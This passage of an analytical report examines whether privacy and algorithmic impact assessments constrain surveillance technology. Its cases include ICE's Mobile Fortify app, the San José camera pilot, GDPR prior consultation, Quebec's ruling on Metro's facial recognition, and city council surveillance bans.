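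ICE was not yet in breach of the memo, because the deadline was still two months away. Its situation was not unusual. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a third-party tally, counts 445 high-impact systems across the government and finds an established impact assessment for only 37. Agencies reported another 91 as in progress and gave no answer for the remaining 317, some of which may have had unreported assessments. Justice Department agencies also had unfinished assessments, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*.

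### What happened after 3 April

The deadline passed without a public sign that ICE had finished, and Cox reported on 5 June that officers were still stopping people and scanning their faces with the app. DHS then updated its inventory. EconoTimes dates the new version to 12 June, but FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) dates its posting to July. The update still listed Mobile Fortify as deployed and high-impact. DHS now stated that it had established sufficient monitoring protocols, but it gave no monitoring results or error rate.

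The gap has at least three possible explanations. ICE may have met the deadline but been slow to publish, received a waiver, or carried on without the required safeguards. The inventory does not show which is correct, because it records whether an agency has done an assessment but does not require the agency to publish it. DHS did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment.

The update suggests that the deadline had some effect on other systems. ICE retired a tool that scored how likely immigrants were to abscond, which it had used since 2019, and an AI tool that screened job applicants' CVs. The CV tool's impact assessment was unfinished in January. ICE did not explain either decision, so the timing is only suggestive, but the memo was meant to make agencies shut down unassessed systems.

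Other changes reduced what the public could see. ICE moved its number-plate tool, operational since September 2025, back to pilot status. The memo exempts pilots from most safeguards if they are small and short. ICE also removed the tool's safeguard entries, all of which had read "in progress". CBP decided that a mobile identity tool for travellers was not high-impact and deleted the safeguard information it had already supplied. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, complained that CBP had done the work and then erased the evidence. A downgrade can be correct, and DHS did justify the one for its visa database. But DHS ought to give its reasons every time, because downgrading a system saves it work.

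A revised DHS directive on AI took effect in September 2026 and lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that this includes the directive's prohibitions, such as the one on improper large-scale monitoring of individuals. Waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so on its face the waiver power does not override section 208 or the memo. Bowman objects that waivers need no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public, and no expiry date. ICE says that its use of AI remains subject to governance, documentation and reporting rules, and that it will check a new $125 million monitoring contract against the directive. Those assurances carry less weight when one official in the same department can waive the directive's requirements.

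### Why courts seldom force an agency to write a PIA

Section 208 does not give people a right to sue, so they have to use the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging agency decisions. They must also show that they have standing, meaning a concrete injury that a court order could repair. EPIC has lost on standing twice in the federal appeals court in Washington.

In 2017 EPIC asked the courts to stop a presidential commission on election integrity from collecting voter records until it had published a PIA. EPIC argued that the missing PIA deprived it of information. The judges held that Congress wrote section 208 to make agencies consider the privacy of the people in their records, in this case voters, and EPIC was not a voter. They also reasoned that if the court stopped the collection, the commission would no longer need a PIA, and EPIC would be less likely to get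 the information it wanted.

EPIC also sued over the government's plan to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census, this time relying on members who would have to answer the question. In June 2019 the court ruled that these members had not shown a privacy injury either, because the law keeps census answers confidential and the court would not assume that officials would disclose them unlawfully.

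These rulings follow ordinary standing doctrine, but they leave hardly anyone able to enforce section 208. Groups that monitor agencies have not suffered the kind of injury that standing requires. People whose information is in the records may have been injured in that way without knowing it, because the missing PIA would have told them about the system.

Someone whom officers had scanned with Mobile Fortify would have a better claim to standing, since CBP is holding their photograph for 15 years. But ICE would point to its threshold analysis and the older PIAs, and even a court that found them inadequate might order only a better document. An agency can produce one quickly. In early 2025, federal employees sued over a new email system that the Office of Personnel Management had launched without a PIA. Within days the office produced one, while maintaining that the law did not require it,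 and the judge refused to halt the system.

Opponents of Mobile Fortify have therefore looked for other grounds to challenge it. Biometric Update's *ICE biometrics underpin broader surveillance network, report argues*, which summarises a report by three advocacy groups, mentions a lawsuit in Maine that accuses DHS of using the app to intimidate people who filmed arrests. This claim concerns what officers did to particular people, so it avoids the difficulty of proving that a missing impact assessment caused harm.

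### What outsiders managed to find out

Freedom of information requests have achieved more than lawsuits over privacy impact assessments, because anyone may ask for a federal record without showing an injury. Requests work only if the record exists. The threshold analysis existed, and it gave critics their strongest evidence.

| Fact | True from | How the public learned it |
|---|---|---|
| ICE officers were identifying people with a phone app | May 2025 | Leaked emails, June 2025 |
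| Privacy officers had decided that existing documents were enough | By May 2025 | Records request, autumn 2025 |
| NEC supplied the matching technology | By May 2025 | DHS inventory, January 2026 |
| ICE had not finished its AI impact assessment | May 2025 | DHS inventory, January 2026 |
| ICE had approved an app for local police through another threshold analysis | By September 2025 | Records request, June 2026 |

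A published PIA would have told people most of this before officers scanned anyone. Nine senators asked ICE in September 2025 whether it had conducted a threshold analysis or a PIA. Markey (2025) complained that ICE had not replied by 3 November, although the threshold analysis had existed for months. DHS had also told 404 Media that it would not "confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods". Officers were openly scanning people's faces in public, so the case for secrecy was weaker here than for some other police methods.

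DHS's public AI inventory has been useful but incomplete. In February 2025 the inspector general found that DHS had left 66 AI uses out of its public reporting, including ICE's facial recognition, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). Lawfare reports that ICE was running about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed 23, based on records that advocacy groups won in a freedom of information lawsuit. By February 2026, GAO found that the new inventory contained the required information. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, nevertheless argue that the public cannot use it to judge what the systems do. The inventory can meet the requirements and still have this limitation, because "in progress" is a valid entry even for an app that officers have used for eight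 months.

The DHS inspector general could investigate those entries. The office is still auditing facial recognition elsewhere in DHS, and in October 2026 *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding* (Cope and Ladun, 2026) described its finding that TSA was not properly protecting passengers' face data. A similar audit of Mobile Fortify could establish when ICE finished its impact assessment and whether it tested the app on photographs taken in the street. ICE could still reject the audit's recommendations, as it did in 2023 over phone-location data.

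## Do assessments change design decisions or become box-ticking?

An assessment has worked if it leads an organisation to build, buy or switch on something different from what it would otherwise have chosen, or to drop the project. Nobody can observe that alternative, so even a researcher with full access to a company's files has to estimate it. Suppose a company assesses 100 products and changes 30 of them before launch. If its engineers and lawyers would have caught 20 of those problems anyway, the assessments changed ten products. The real effect is larger if some managers dropped bad ideas to avoid defending them on the form, but those ideas would not be among the 100 products assessed.

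A convincing study would take similar projects, require assessments for a randomly chosen half and compare the resulting designs. No one seems to have run such a study. The next best evidence comes from comparing similar projects whose assessments differed in quality, or from following a single project closely enough to see why its design changed. Reports by the people who fill in the forms are weaker, because they have to guess what the design would have been without the assessment. Opinions from people who have only read or tried out a form are weaker still.

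### What 45 studies add up to

Most of the published research consists of reports and opinions. *Privacy impact assessments in the wild* (Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues, 2024) searched four academic databases for studies of PIAs and DPIAs in real use and kept 45 of 746 papers. Thirty contained original research, of which only four used surveys. The rest were mostly case studies and interviews, and the review found that few of them properly explained how they gathered and analysed what people said. More than a third of the 45 papers were at least partly first-hand accounts by people who had worked on assessments, at Nokia or Vodafone for example, and who had some reason to think the work worthwhile.

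The reviewers sorted the benefits and drawbacks that these papers mention. The most common benefit was help with legal compliance and with talking to regulators, followed by advice on how to do assessments well, and then protecting individuals from harm. The most common drawback was weak methods, followed by badly conducted assessments and perfunctory ones, which staff complete and then "put on a shelf". These counts show what people in the field talk about, but the reviewers warn against reading them as a ranking of importance.

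Studies have reached contradictory findings on whether assessments achieve their aims, and Iwaya and colleagues conclude that answering the question requires better research designs. This lack of good evidence does not show that assessments fail.

### Two agencies and one kind of chip

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is a 2008 study of two US identification projects by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley. In the mid-2000s, the State Department and DHS both planned to put radio chips that can be read from a distance into travel documents. Section 208 of the E-Government Act applied to both, so the large difference in how the two departments handled privacy cannot be due to the statute.

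The State Department wanted every new passport to have a chip holding the owner's photograph and personal details. Its privacy impact assessment was cursory, and the original design would have let anyone with a suitable reader read the data. When the department asked for public comments in 2005, it received more than 2,000, nearly all hostile. It then added shielding to the cover and a digital lock that blocks access to the chip until an official scans the printed page.

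DHS planned to put chips in the forms that foreign visitors carry. It had a privacy office with experienced staff, wrote detailed assessments, put only a serial number on each chip, and kept personal details in a separate database. Bamberger and Mulligan attributed the difference to the expertise and standing of the privacy staff and to outside scrutiny of DHS.

The comparison covers only two projects, and DHS might have chosen a bare serial number anyway for reasons of cost or security. Iwaya and colleagues, who include the two researchers' study in their review, also rate it lower because it says too little about its methods. Still, it compares projects under the same legal duty, which hardly any other study does, and the pattern is plausible. One difficulty is that the clearest design change happened at the State Department, where the assessment was worse, and public comments seem to have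 forced that change.

Two decades later, DHS privacy officers decided that existing documents were enough for Mobile Fortify, even though the statute had not changed. If the same duty can produce such different results in the same department, a good deal depends on who works in the privacy office and whether their superiors want to hear from them.

### Tents and lived-in vehicles in San José

In July 2023 the city council of San José, California, told its staff to find out whether software could help enforce the city's 72-hour parking limit. Staff mounted cameras on a municipal vehicle, which drove periodically through one council district. Companies used the images to train software to recognise potholes, blocked bike lanes, dumped rubbish, tents, and vehicles that people might be living in.

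The city's digital privacy office expected objections and was already working with Data & Society, an American research institute, on an algorithmic impact assessment. The assessment would let community organisations respond to the pilot and influence its scope before the city used the technology more widely. *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025) gives the institute's account of what happened.

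Many of the residents who raised concerns worked for immigrants' rights, and the city separately approached organisations that represent homeless people. Residents feared that the city would use the detections to penalise people instead of helping them find housing. They asked whether the technology was for enforcement, public safety or putting people in touch with services. They also raised problems beyond the software, such as high rents, long shelter waiting lists and poor mental health support, and questioned whether the city was doing enough about them.

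While the assessment was still under way, Todd Feathers wrote a front-page Guardian article calling the pilot the first automated surveillance of homelessness in the country. The public response was fierce, and one advocacy group called the pilot dystopian. City staff told SFGate that they would reassess the project. The city then dropped encampments, lived-in vehicles and "vehicle blight" from its list of things to detect, and refocused the project on road safety.

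Young and Kneese write that the article raised many of the same concerns as the assessment but was better at getting a response from the city. They conclude that assessments rarely contain anything that compels an organisation to act on the findings, and that organisations often respond more readily to political backlash and legal liability than to documented community concerns. Their conclusion is easier to believe because it goes against the interest of an institute that carries out assessments.

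The assessment did contribute something, however. Residents had named road safety as a priority during the sessions, which may explain what the city chose to do after it gave up looking for tents, apparently because of the newspaper article. Young and Kneese also think that hearing from the community changes how city workers see a project, which would have made the staff more willing to back down. It is unclear whether the city would have ignored the residents without the article. Their feedback was meant to shape the pilot's findings, and the article came out before the city had to decide whether to act on it.

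The case is also a poor example of a *prior* assessment, because the vehicle was already driving through the district and companies were already training their software on the pictures. A change of scope ended the city's interest in finding tents but would not by itself remove what the software had learned.

Young and Kneese recommend that future assessors report directly to senior officials and hold public sessions, with separate ones for those most at risk. City staff had told them that an earlier public assessment could have answered some of the concerns in the article. They also suggest working with journalists, but admit that this can damage relations with the organisation whose systems the assessors need to see, and the assessment would not have been possible without the city's cooperation.

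### 107 assessments at a streaming company

Company practice is harder to study, since few firms let researchers read their assessments. Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, pointed to the need for research on how assessments fit into real organisations. Ashar, Ginena and colleagues (2024) did some of this research in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale*, analysing 107 assessments at a large audio-streaming company and interviewing eight of its staff. The assessed systems recommend music and podcasts or handle subscriptions, so none of them is surveillance in the ordinary sense.

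The company had set central requirements for its algorithms in 2021. Product teams answered more than two dozen questions about each system, including what could go wrong in a realistic worst case and whether they had changed anything to prevent harm. A trained representative reviewed the answers and made a plan to address the problems.

Some designs changed. Ashar and colleagues report that the process helped teams limit their use of data to what they needed, beyond what privacy law required, and add safeguards against unintentionally amplifying content. It also led to formal projects that improved search and recommendations. One would hope for the same reduction in data use from a data protection impact assessment of a surveillance product. But the researchers do not say how many systems were behind each reported result, the teams' answers mixed changes they had made with changes they planned,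 and the researchers had helped conduct the assessments they were evaluating.

The assessments seem to have found plenty of problems, and most of the difficulty was in acting on them. Teams found it hard to put problems they had identified ahead of other commitments until the company made such work a general priority. Many did not know what level of measured unfairness should make them act. Some had inherited old systems that nobody on the team fully understood, and teams whose systems took data from another team's system had little influence over what that team fixed. Teams also often lacked the time or the engineers to run the tests they were supposed to run.

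Another reason not to carry the good results over to surveillance is that the people at risk of harm may not be the customers. A streaming company that serves neglected listeners better may keep them as subscribers. But a facial recognition supplier sells to the shop, and scanning fewer passers-by does not make the product better to the shop and may well make it worse.

### What the published forms and the people who write them reveal

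Canadian departments publish their assessments, but these do not settle whether assessments change design decisions. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a non-profit research group, counted 22 by August 2024, more than five years after the Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect. Its *AI Governance on the Ground* explains that nearly half concerned immigration systems and that departments had often left the early ones to their IT staff. If only technical staff fill in the form, departments are unlikely to use it to decide whether the system should exist.

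A published assessment also shows only the department's final design. Canadian departments complete the questionnaire twice, which produces much better evidence, but the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells them to publish only the second version. Comparing the two versions would show which answers changed. Some would have changed for reasons other than the assessment, but a researcher could ask the project team about each one. This would probably be the cheapest good study of whether assessments change designs.

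Interviews with practitioners can reveal their attitudes, but not whether assessments changed designs. For *Changes in Conducting Data Protection Risk Assessment*, Zarrabi, Wagner and Boiten (2023) held focus groups with privacy professionals in January 2018, four months before the GDPR took effect, and put the same questions to a partly overlapping group in November 2019. By then, awareness of data protection had clearly improved, but assessments had not become much easier to do. A data protection officer said practitioners were still "making an educated guess", and a consultant described estimates of likelihood as "finger in the wind".

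Participants found templates much more useful for demonstrating compliance than for thinking about people's data. One said of their ten-minute training, "I could just click through." Others complained that colleagues assumed the data protection officer should write every DPIA, which lets the people who design a product avoid the exercise altogether. The GDPR had made the assessment compulsory, but it had evidently not made organisations any better at it in the first 18 months. The second group had only ten people, most of them consultants, so these findings reflect only how people in the profession felt.

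The Dutch evidence is of a similar kind. Zarrabi and colleagues cite an earlier study, based on interviews with Dutch data protection officers, which concluded that assessments focused on consequences for the business instead of people's rights. Researchers from Utrecht University guided 15 Dutch public bodies through a human rights assessment of their algorithms and reported on the pilots in 2024. Such pilots can show whether officials can use a method and what they get out of the discussion. But these bodies were motivated volunteers with expert help, and there was no comparison group of similar projects without an assessment, so the pilots cannot show how many algorithms would have turned out differently.

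Research on the forms themselves offers the least direct evidence on whether assessments change design decisions. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), students tried out three questionnaires, including Canada's, while playing roles in an organisation. According to a summary in *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024), the design of the form influenced which risks the students noticed and whom they held responsible for them. A badly chosen set of questions could therefore steer a conscientious team away from the main danger. Bogucka and colleagues, who work at Nokia's research arm, then built a broader template with 20 practitioners and compliance experts. Another 13 people compared a report based on it with a more conventional one and found the new one more complete. Neither experiment set out to test whether a more complete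 report leads anyone to build a different product.

### How an assessment turns into paperwork

The studies may be weak on outcomes, but they are fairly consistent about what goes wrong, and the most familiar complaint is that assessments come too late. Iwaya and colleagues found repeated reports of assessments done after the organisation had fixed the design and spent most of the money. A late assessment is unlikely to change much, even when its author is honest. Suppose the hypothetical shop could install its cameras for €30,000 and run them for €5,000 a year, or buy locked cabinets and security tags that would work nearly as well for €25,000 over three years. Before the shop signs the contract, the cameras would cost €45,000 over the same period, so the cabinets and tags are cheaper. Once it has paid for the installation, the cameras would cost only another €15,000. A manager who weighs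 up the costs in good faith will then prefer the cameras, and can truthfully write in the DPIA that the alternative is more expensive.

Defenders of assessment can fairly reply that this is an argument for an earlier deadline. Companies can assess earlier without being required to. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* describes an internal Microsoft standard under which reviewers look at the assessment before development starts. A late assessment can still be useful, since the shop could raise its match threshold or shorten its watchlist after installing the cameras, but abandoning the system at that point would be expensive.

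Self-scoring causes a different problem, as FC Barcelona's low risk ratings showed. Canada has tried to reduce the guesswork with fixed questions and points, but departments still answer the questions themselves. In one of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, a department scored its machine-learning system at 30 points, which put it at Level I. At that level, the department didn't need peer review or have to notify the people affected, and it could let the system make decisions without direct human involvement. The rating may well have been right, but no outside expert has to check low scores, which departments have the most reason to want.

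Scores are easier to challenge than prose, however. A reader who disagrees with a published answer can work out how a different one would have changed the total, but it is hard to say exactly what is wrong with a paragraph that calls a risk "manageable". The World Privacy Forum worries that users will misinterpret the scores or make errors, especially if the guidance is poor. This seems a smaller danger than the rules that depend on the score, and a government could address it by reviewing a random sample of low-scoring projects.

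The objection that scholars have developed furthest is that assessments are too narrow. Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and colleagues argued in 2021 that an "impact" is a stand-in for a harm, chosen because an organisation can measure it and be held accountable for it. In facial recognition, the rate of false alerts for each ethnic group is one such impact. Cameras also keep some people away from demonstrations, but no one has turned that harm into an impact, so assessments leave it out. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2023), which compares environmental, human rights and privacy assessments, warns against relying on self-assessment and narrow technical measures.

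The best answer to Metcalf and colleagues is that narrow measures get results. Essex Police switched off its cameras over error rates, and a force probably would not have done so over a broader concern, such as the cameras' effect on the atmosphere of the high street. Broad assessments can also be too vague to use. The streaming company's teams could not act on the academic categories of harm, even after training. Organisations therefore face a trade-off between questions they can answer and more fundamental ones, which critics sometimes overlook. For surveillance, though, the question of whether to watch people at all matters so much that an assessment limited to error rates is inadequate.

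The effect of an assessment also depends on who can say no. In-house assessors and outside consultants are both paid by the organisation they assess, and Iwaya and colleagues report that clients sometimes press for wording that hides the main problems from potential critics. It helps if someone senior has to sign. In the Dutch interviews, requiring signatures from the key people involved improved both their engagement and the quality of the reports. Bamberger and Mulligan's account of DHS also suggests that a well-regarded privacy office can win internal arguments, but it relies on persuasion, which may fail when a manager has promised ministers a system by a certain date.

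### Compliance as a symbol

Some critics think these problems come from how companies and courts interpret vague laws, rather than from defects in the procedure. Ari Waldman, an American privacy scholar, argued in 2020 that privacy law is developing the same way as workplace discrimination law, which the sociologist Lauren Edelman had studied. In this pattern, a legislature passes a vague duty, and companies respond by appointing officers, writing policies and filling in forms, all designed around their own interests. Regulators and judges, who need some way of telling good companies from bad ones, come to accept the officers and forms as proof of compliance. The paperwork eventually becomes what the law requires, even if nobody set out to cheat.

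Much of what the focus groups described fits Waldman's theory of symbolic compliance. One participant explained that a school can protect its reputation after a data breach by blaming an individual staff member, on the ground that it had trained that person, even if the training lasted only ten minutes. But symbolic compliance depends on an audience that accepts it, and sometimes the audience stops doing so. The Spanish cases of 2025 are harder to fit into the theory because the regulator examined thick files of assessments and did not accept them as proof.

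In a 2017 article, Reuben Binns made a careful case for the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) as "meta-regulation", a middle course between writing detailed rules for every product and trusting companies to regulate themselves. The company assesses its own risks, because it knows its own systems best, and the regulator supervises how well it does so. On this view, companies are meant to assess themselves, so an objection to the DPIA would have to be that nobody supervises them.

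That objection is serious, because regulators seldom have the staff to examine assessments in depth, according to several studies in Iwaya and colleagues' review. Binns's argument therefore seems right about what the DPIA could be but too generous about most DPIAs in practice. Supervisors do not need to read every assessment. Tax authorities audit a small minority of returns, and the possibility of an audit affects how people fill in the rest. But the chance of review has to be high enough for a project manager to consider it, and outside Spain it has generally been too low.

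Andrew Selbst, a law professor, offers a more modest defence. He argued in 2021 that companies will filter any assessment through their own routines and their fear of liability, so we should not expect it to transform how they design things. But outsiders will still learn from the documents what companies know and how they decide, and lawmakers can use this to write better rules later. There are encouraging examples of outsiders using such documents. The Spanish regulator built its case against Aena largely from Aena's own assessments, and critics of Mobile Fortify got their best evidence from a form that officials had filled in to avoid writing a longer one.

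Using assessments to improve designs conflicts with using them for enforcement. An engineer who wants to think clearly about a product's dangers should write them all down, but a lawyer who expects a regulator to read the result will advise against it. As assessments become more useful to enforcers, companies are likely to write them less candidly, unless regulators treat an honestly recorded risk more leniently than one left out.

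### The lesson from environmental statements, and its limits

Clarke traced privacy impact assessment back to environmental assessment, which researchers have studied for more than fifty years. The US Supreme Court held in 1989 that the federal environmental assessment statute "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action", so an agency may proceed with a damaging project once it has properly described the damage. The predictions in environmental assessments have also often been poor. The ecologist Ralf Buckley compared testable predictions in Australian environmental statements with later measurements and found that their average accuracy was 44 percent.

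Yet the statements did change projects. The political scientist Serge Taylor studied how two American agencies, the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service, responded to the duty to prepare them. In *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), he found that the duty worked where an agency employed its own environmental specialists and outside groups could sue it. Managers listened to the specialists because they feared a lawsuit, and the outside groups drew on what the specialists had put on record. Bamberger and Mulligan later found something similar for privacy. Taylor's finding suggests that the choice between better internal staff and outside pressure is partly a false one.

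A full environmental impact statement is slow and expensive, and an agency can avoid one by adding safeguards to a project until it can declare that no significant damage remains. In the 1990s, federal officials estimated that agencies wrote about 50,000 short assessments a year and only about 500 full statements. Bradley Karkkainen, a law professor, argued in 2002 that the wish to avoid the full procedure may have improved more projects than the procedure did, although hardly anyone checked later whether the safeguards were in place or worked.

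The GDPR's rule on prior consultation creates the same incentive. A controller can get its remaining risk below "high", and so avoid consultation, by storing face templates on customers' own phones or by entering a lower risk score without changing the design. Environmental agencies are also tempted to understate harm, but a neighbour who thinks the damage will be significant can sue.

The comparison with environmental assessments is weaker here. American courts accept that someone who fishes in a river is injured when a project spoils it, whereas EPIC could not show a comparable injury from a missing PIA. Environmental plaintiffs have lost some ground too, since the Supreme Court told judges in 2025 to defer more to agencies' environmental impact statements. Environmental harm is also easier to see. Anyone with the right equipment can sample a river before and after a factory opens, and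 such measurements made it possible for Buckley to check the forecasts. Someone whose face an officer has matched against stored photographs months after the event cannot tell that it happened, and there is no baseline for how freely people would have walked about without the cameras.

Environmental law reaches private companies largely because a dam or a pipeline usually needs a federal permit, so the environmental impact statement has to inform an official's decision. A company that trains a face matcher needs nobody's permission. Opponents of a dam can also hold it up for years, and the threat of delay makes its builders offer concessions, although the same delays hit railways and wind farms that most environmentalists want built. Young and Kneese recommend treating a slower timetable as a benefit in itself. Someone can slow down a city pilot, but a software update often has no timetable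 to slow.

The biggest difference is that a dam stays in one place, so an assessor can study its valley and reach conclusions that hold reasonably well for decades. But the companies that trained their tent-detection software on San José's streets could offer it to any other city, and that city's assessment would begin after the capability had been built.

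## Would outside approval, publication or a ban work better than self-assessment?

An organisation that assesses its own project also decides what the findings mean, and few have announced that they stopped a project because of an assessment. Lawmakers have tried giving that decision to a regulator or an elected council, publishing assessments so that voters and courts can use them, and banning some projects outright. Each approach has a short record so far.

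### Consultations that few controllers request

The GDPR provides an outside check through prior consultation, but only when a controller reports that high risk remains after safeguards. For *The requests for prior consultation*, Osiej and Czarnecki (2020) asked Europe's data protection regulators how many requests they had received since 2018. The table shows some of the answers alongside the number of fines each country had issued by then.

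| Country | Requests for prior consultation | GDPR fines |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | 90 | 5 |
| UK | 10 | 3 |
| Latvia | 5 | 2 |
| Iceland | 5 | 2 |
| Germany | 1 | 26 |
| Poland | None that met the formal requirements | 9 |

Croatia had received 35 requests and Sweden 30. Finland and Sweden together accounted for about 65 percent of the total, which implies that the regulators that replied had received roughly 185 requests between them in more than two years.

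Osiej and Czarnecki suspect that controllers avoid the procedure because they fear fines. That fits Germany. It also fits Iceland, which had few fines and as many requests per head as Finland, but not Britain, which had issued fewer fines than Finland and received about a hundredth as many requests per head. Ignorance of the procedure is probably another reason. The first Polish request failed on formalities, including a faulty power of attorney, and several later ones were ordinary legal questions mislabelled as requests.

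The two writers also think that consulting almost eliminates the risk of later enforcement, so controllers who don't consult are passing up a free benefit. But Aena consulted the regulator twice, went ahead without adopting its suggestion, and was fined €10 million.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which regulates the EU's own institutions, tried to find out why they so seldom consulted it. *EDPS DPIA Survey 2024* (García Sánchez, 2024) reports that the EDPS asked 72 institutions for recent DPIAs after which they had decided not to consult it, and analysed the 79 it received. In 37, the institution had not properly assessed the risks to people. Many had relied too heavily on information security methods.

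Several institutions told the EDPS that they had never consulted it because their safeguards always brought the risk down to an acceptable level. Judging by the sample, many institutions could not have known that. Only 3 of the 79 DPIAs recorded any consultation of the people affected or their representatives.

The survey also shows a way to supervise with less work. The EDPS learned more by requesting a small batch of documents than it had by waiting for consultations. National regulators have far more controllers to watch, but they could sample documents too, perhaps starting with the DPIAs that rate a biometric project "medium".

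Little is known about how consultations end, since regulators seldom publish the outcomes. One indirect sign is how often regulators issue formal warnings, a GDPR power meant for processing that has not yet begun. The Swedish regulator IMY's annual report, *Årsredovisning 2025*, lists 168 corrective measures under the GDPR in 2025. None was a warning, and IMY issued none in 2023 or 2024 either. It may have changed some projects through informal advice, which these figures would not show. But it had little time for planned projects. Complaints doubled to 7,434 in 2025, and only 14 of the 326 investigations it opened began without a complaint.

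In Britain the more basic problem is weak enforcement. *The UK Information Commissioner's Annual Report 2024-25* (Erdos, 2025), a critical review by a legal scholar, finds that the ICO issued no enforcement notices and only two fines under the UK GDPR that year, while Germany and Spain each imposed more than 200 fines. Reprimands fell from 31 to 9. A shop that understates its risk score to avoid consulting the ICO therefore has little reason to worry that anyone will check.

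### Sixty days' notice in Quebec

Companies in Quebec must give the regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information, 60 days' notice of a biometric database, however low they think the risk is. The regulator can then suspend or ban the database. The best test of this power is its inquiry into the grocery and pharmacy group Metro, which wanted to use such a database to recognise suspected shoplifters.

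According to the Commission d'accès à l'information du Québec (2025), Metro gave notice on 6 September 2024. On 2 October investigators asked Metro to wait while they investigated the project, and two weeks later it agreed. On 1 November, four days before the 60 days ran out, the regulator warned that it might prohibit the database. It issued the prohibition on 18 February 2025, before Metro had scanned any customers. None of the nine organisations in the earlier table of European, British and Kenyan cases had to stop that early.

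The argument turned on the wording of the statute on express consent, which covers "verification or confirmation" of a person's identity through biometrics. Metro replied that picking a known thief out of a stream of customers was identification, which the statute does not mention. The regulator held that a one-to-many search verifies identity and a one-to-one check confirms it, so the statute covered both. (Engineers use "verification" for the one-to-one check, which did not help.)

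Metro also argued that no single step of its system used a capture to check identity, because the software captured facial features in one step and compared them in another. The regulator pointed out that a fingerprint lock works in the same way, and that on this reasoning the statute would cover almost nothing. Metro's own form weakened its case further, because the alternative it listed for people who refused the scan was to stay out of the shop.

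Fourteen months later the regulator ruled more favourably on a different question. National Law Review's *The CAI's Facial Recognition Ruling* (2026) reports that on 1 April 2026 the regulator found the planned collection "necessary" under Quebec's general privacy law. Metro had documented theft losses of about C$30 million in 2024, shown that it had tried less intrusive measures, and limited the pilot to ten named stores. It promised to keep no templates of people who did not match and to keep templates of those who did for at most 18 months. It must now report on false matches and bias every six months for two years. The ban over consent stands while Metro appeals, so the pilot is still not lawful.

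During the inquiry, an official also questioned the suppliers. One said he "had no idea" how the system turned faces into templates, because he only resold it. Another could not give error rates because the algorithm belonged to someone else. A self-assessment might well have missed this, since a company can copy a supplier's brochure into its DPIA without questioning the supplier.

The reasoning behind the 2026 decision is harder to defend. The regulator said it was "perplexed" by the weak evidence that the systems worked, yet concluded that the benefits outweighed the intrusion. Without a detection rate or a false match rate, nobody could have done even the simple calculation in the shop example. The six-monthly reports could supply the missing rates, and the regulator has reserved the right to change its mind. In effect it approved a trial, which seems reasonable for ten stores but would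 not be for a thousand.

Metro is also an unusual case, since most biometric notices to the regulator evidently pass without a formal decision. Langlois' *Use of biometric data* (2025), a law firm's note, counts 124 such notices in 2023–24, 118 of them from businesses. Torys' *La CAI du Québec ordonne à l'entreprise de cesser la collecte* (2025) describes a September 2024 ruling as only the tenth on biometrics since 2000.

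That tenth ruling shows that notice offers little protection when the regulator is slow. In October 2020, the printing company Transcontinental gave notice of a system that partly relied on facial recognition to control entry to its premises during the pandemic. By the time the Commission d'accès à l'information du Québec (2024) ruled, almost four years later, the company had unlawfully collected its employees' biometric data. The regulator can intervene during the 60 days, but a company that hears nothing can start using its system.

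### What happened when city councils had to vote

Some American cities require a vote of the elected council before a city department can use a surveillance tool. Seattle adopted an ordinance of this kind in 2017, Oakland in 2018 and San Francisco in 2019. The department must first publish a report or a policy on the tool and take public comments. Oakland's council may approve a tool only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs and that no less harmful alternative would work as well. This is close to the necessity test in Article 35, but the council applies it instead of the department that wants the tool.

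Councils have been much more willing to ban whole technologies than to refuse a particular product that the police have already chosen. San Francisco's ordinance prohibited city departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. Oakland did the same in July 2019, and in 2021 also banned predictive policing software. Seattle's council spent more than four years reviewing tools that the city had owned before the law, and approved them with conditions. In 2024 it approved a network of street cameras linked to a police control room, over the objections of the city's own surveillance working group. Oakland's council approved a contract for number-plate readers in December 2025 after its privacy commission had opposed it.

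The conditions that a council attaches to its approval still matter. When Seattle extended its cameras in 2025, the council added a rule that would switch them off for 60 days if federal authorities demanded footage for immigration enforcement. The police would have been unlikely to include that rule in an assessment they wrote themselves. But a council answers to voters, and after a year of high crime most voters want cameras. In March 2024 San Franciscans passed Proposition E, which lets their police use a new surveillance tool for up to a year before the board of supervisors approves a policy for it.

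Police have also found ways round the rules. San Francisco officers arrested a man in a gun case in 2020 after a regional intelligence centre, which the ban did not cover, matched his face. The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that the city's police had asked outside agencies for at least five face searches since the ban, none of which produced a match. It also reported that officers in Austin, Texas, had received the results of at least 13 face searches from a neighbouring force.

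New Orleans is the most serious case. Its council banned facial recognition in 2020, then in 2022 allowed searches for suspects in violent crimes and required reports to the council. In May 2025 The Washington Post revealed that a private non-profit, Project NOLA, had been running live facial recognition on more than 200 cameras since early 2023 and sending alerts to officers' phones. The alerts had contributed to at least 34 arrests, but the required reports omitted them. The police chief had suspended the alerts in April. The ordinance applied to the city's police, who did not own the cameras or the software.

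The bans appear to have had some effect. New York's police, who faced no ban, received 9,850 internal requests for face searches in 2019. New York has about ten times San Francisco's population, so at the same rate San Francisco's officers would have made nearly a thousand requests a year. The known figure is five in five years. Some searches have surely escaped notice, but hundreds would have to be missing every year for the ban to have had no effect.

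### Publication without a vote

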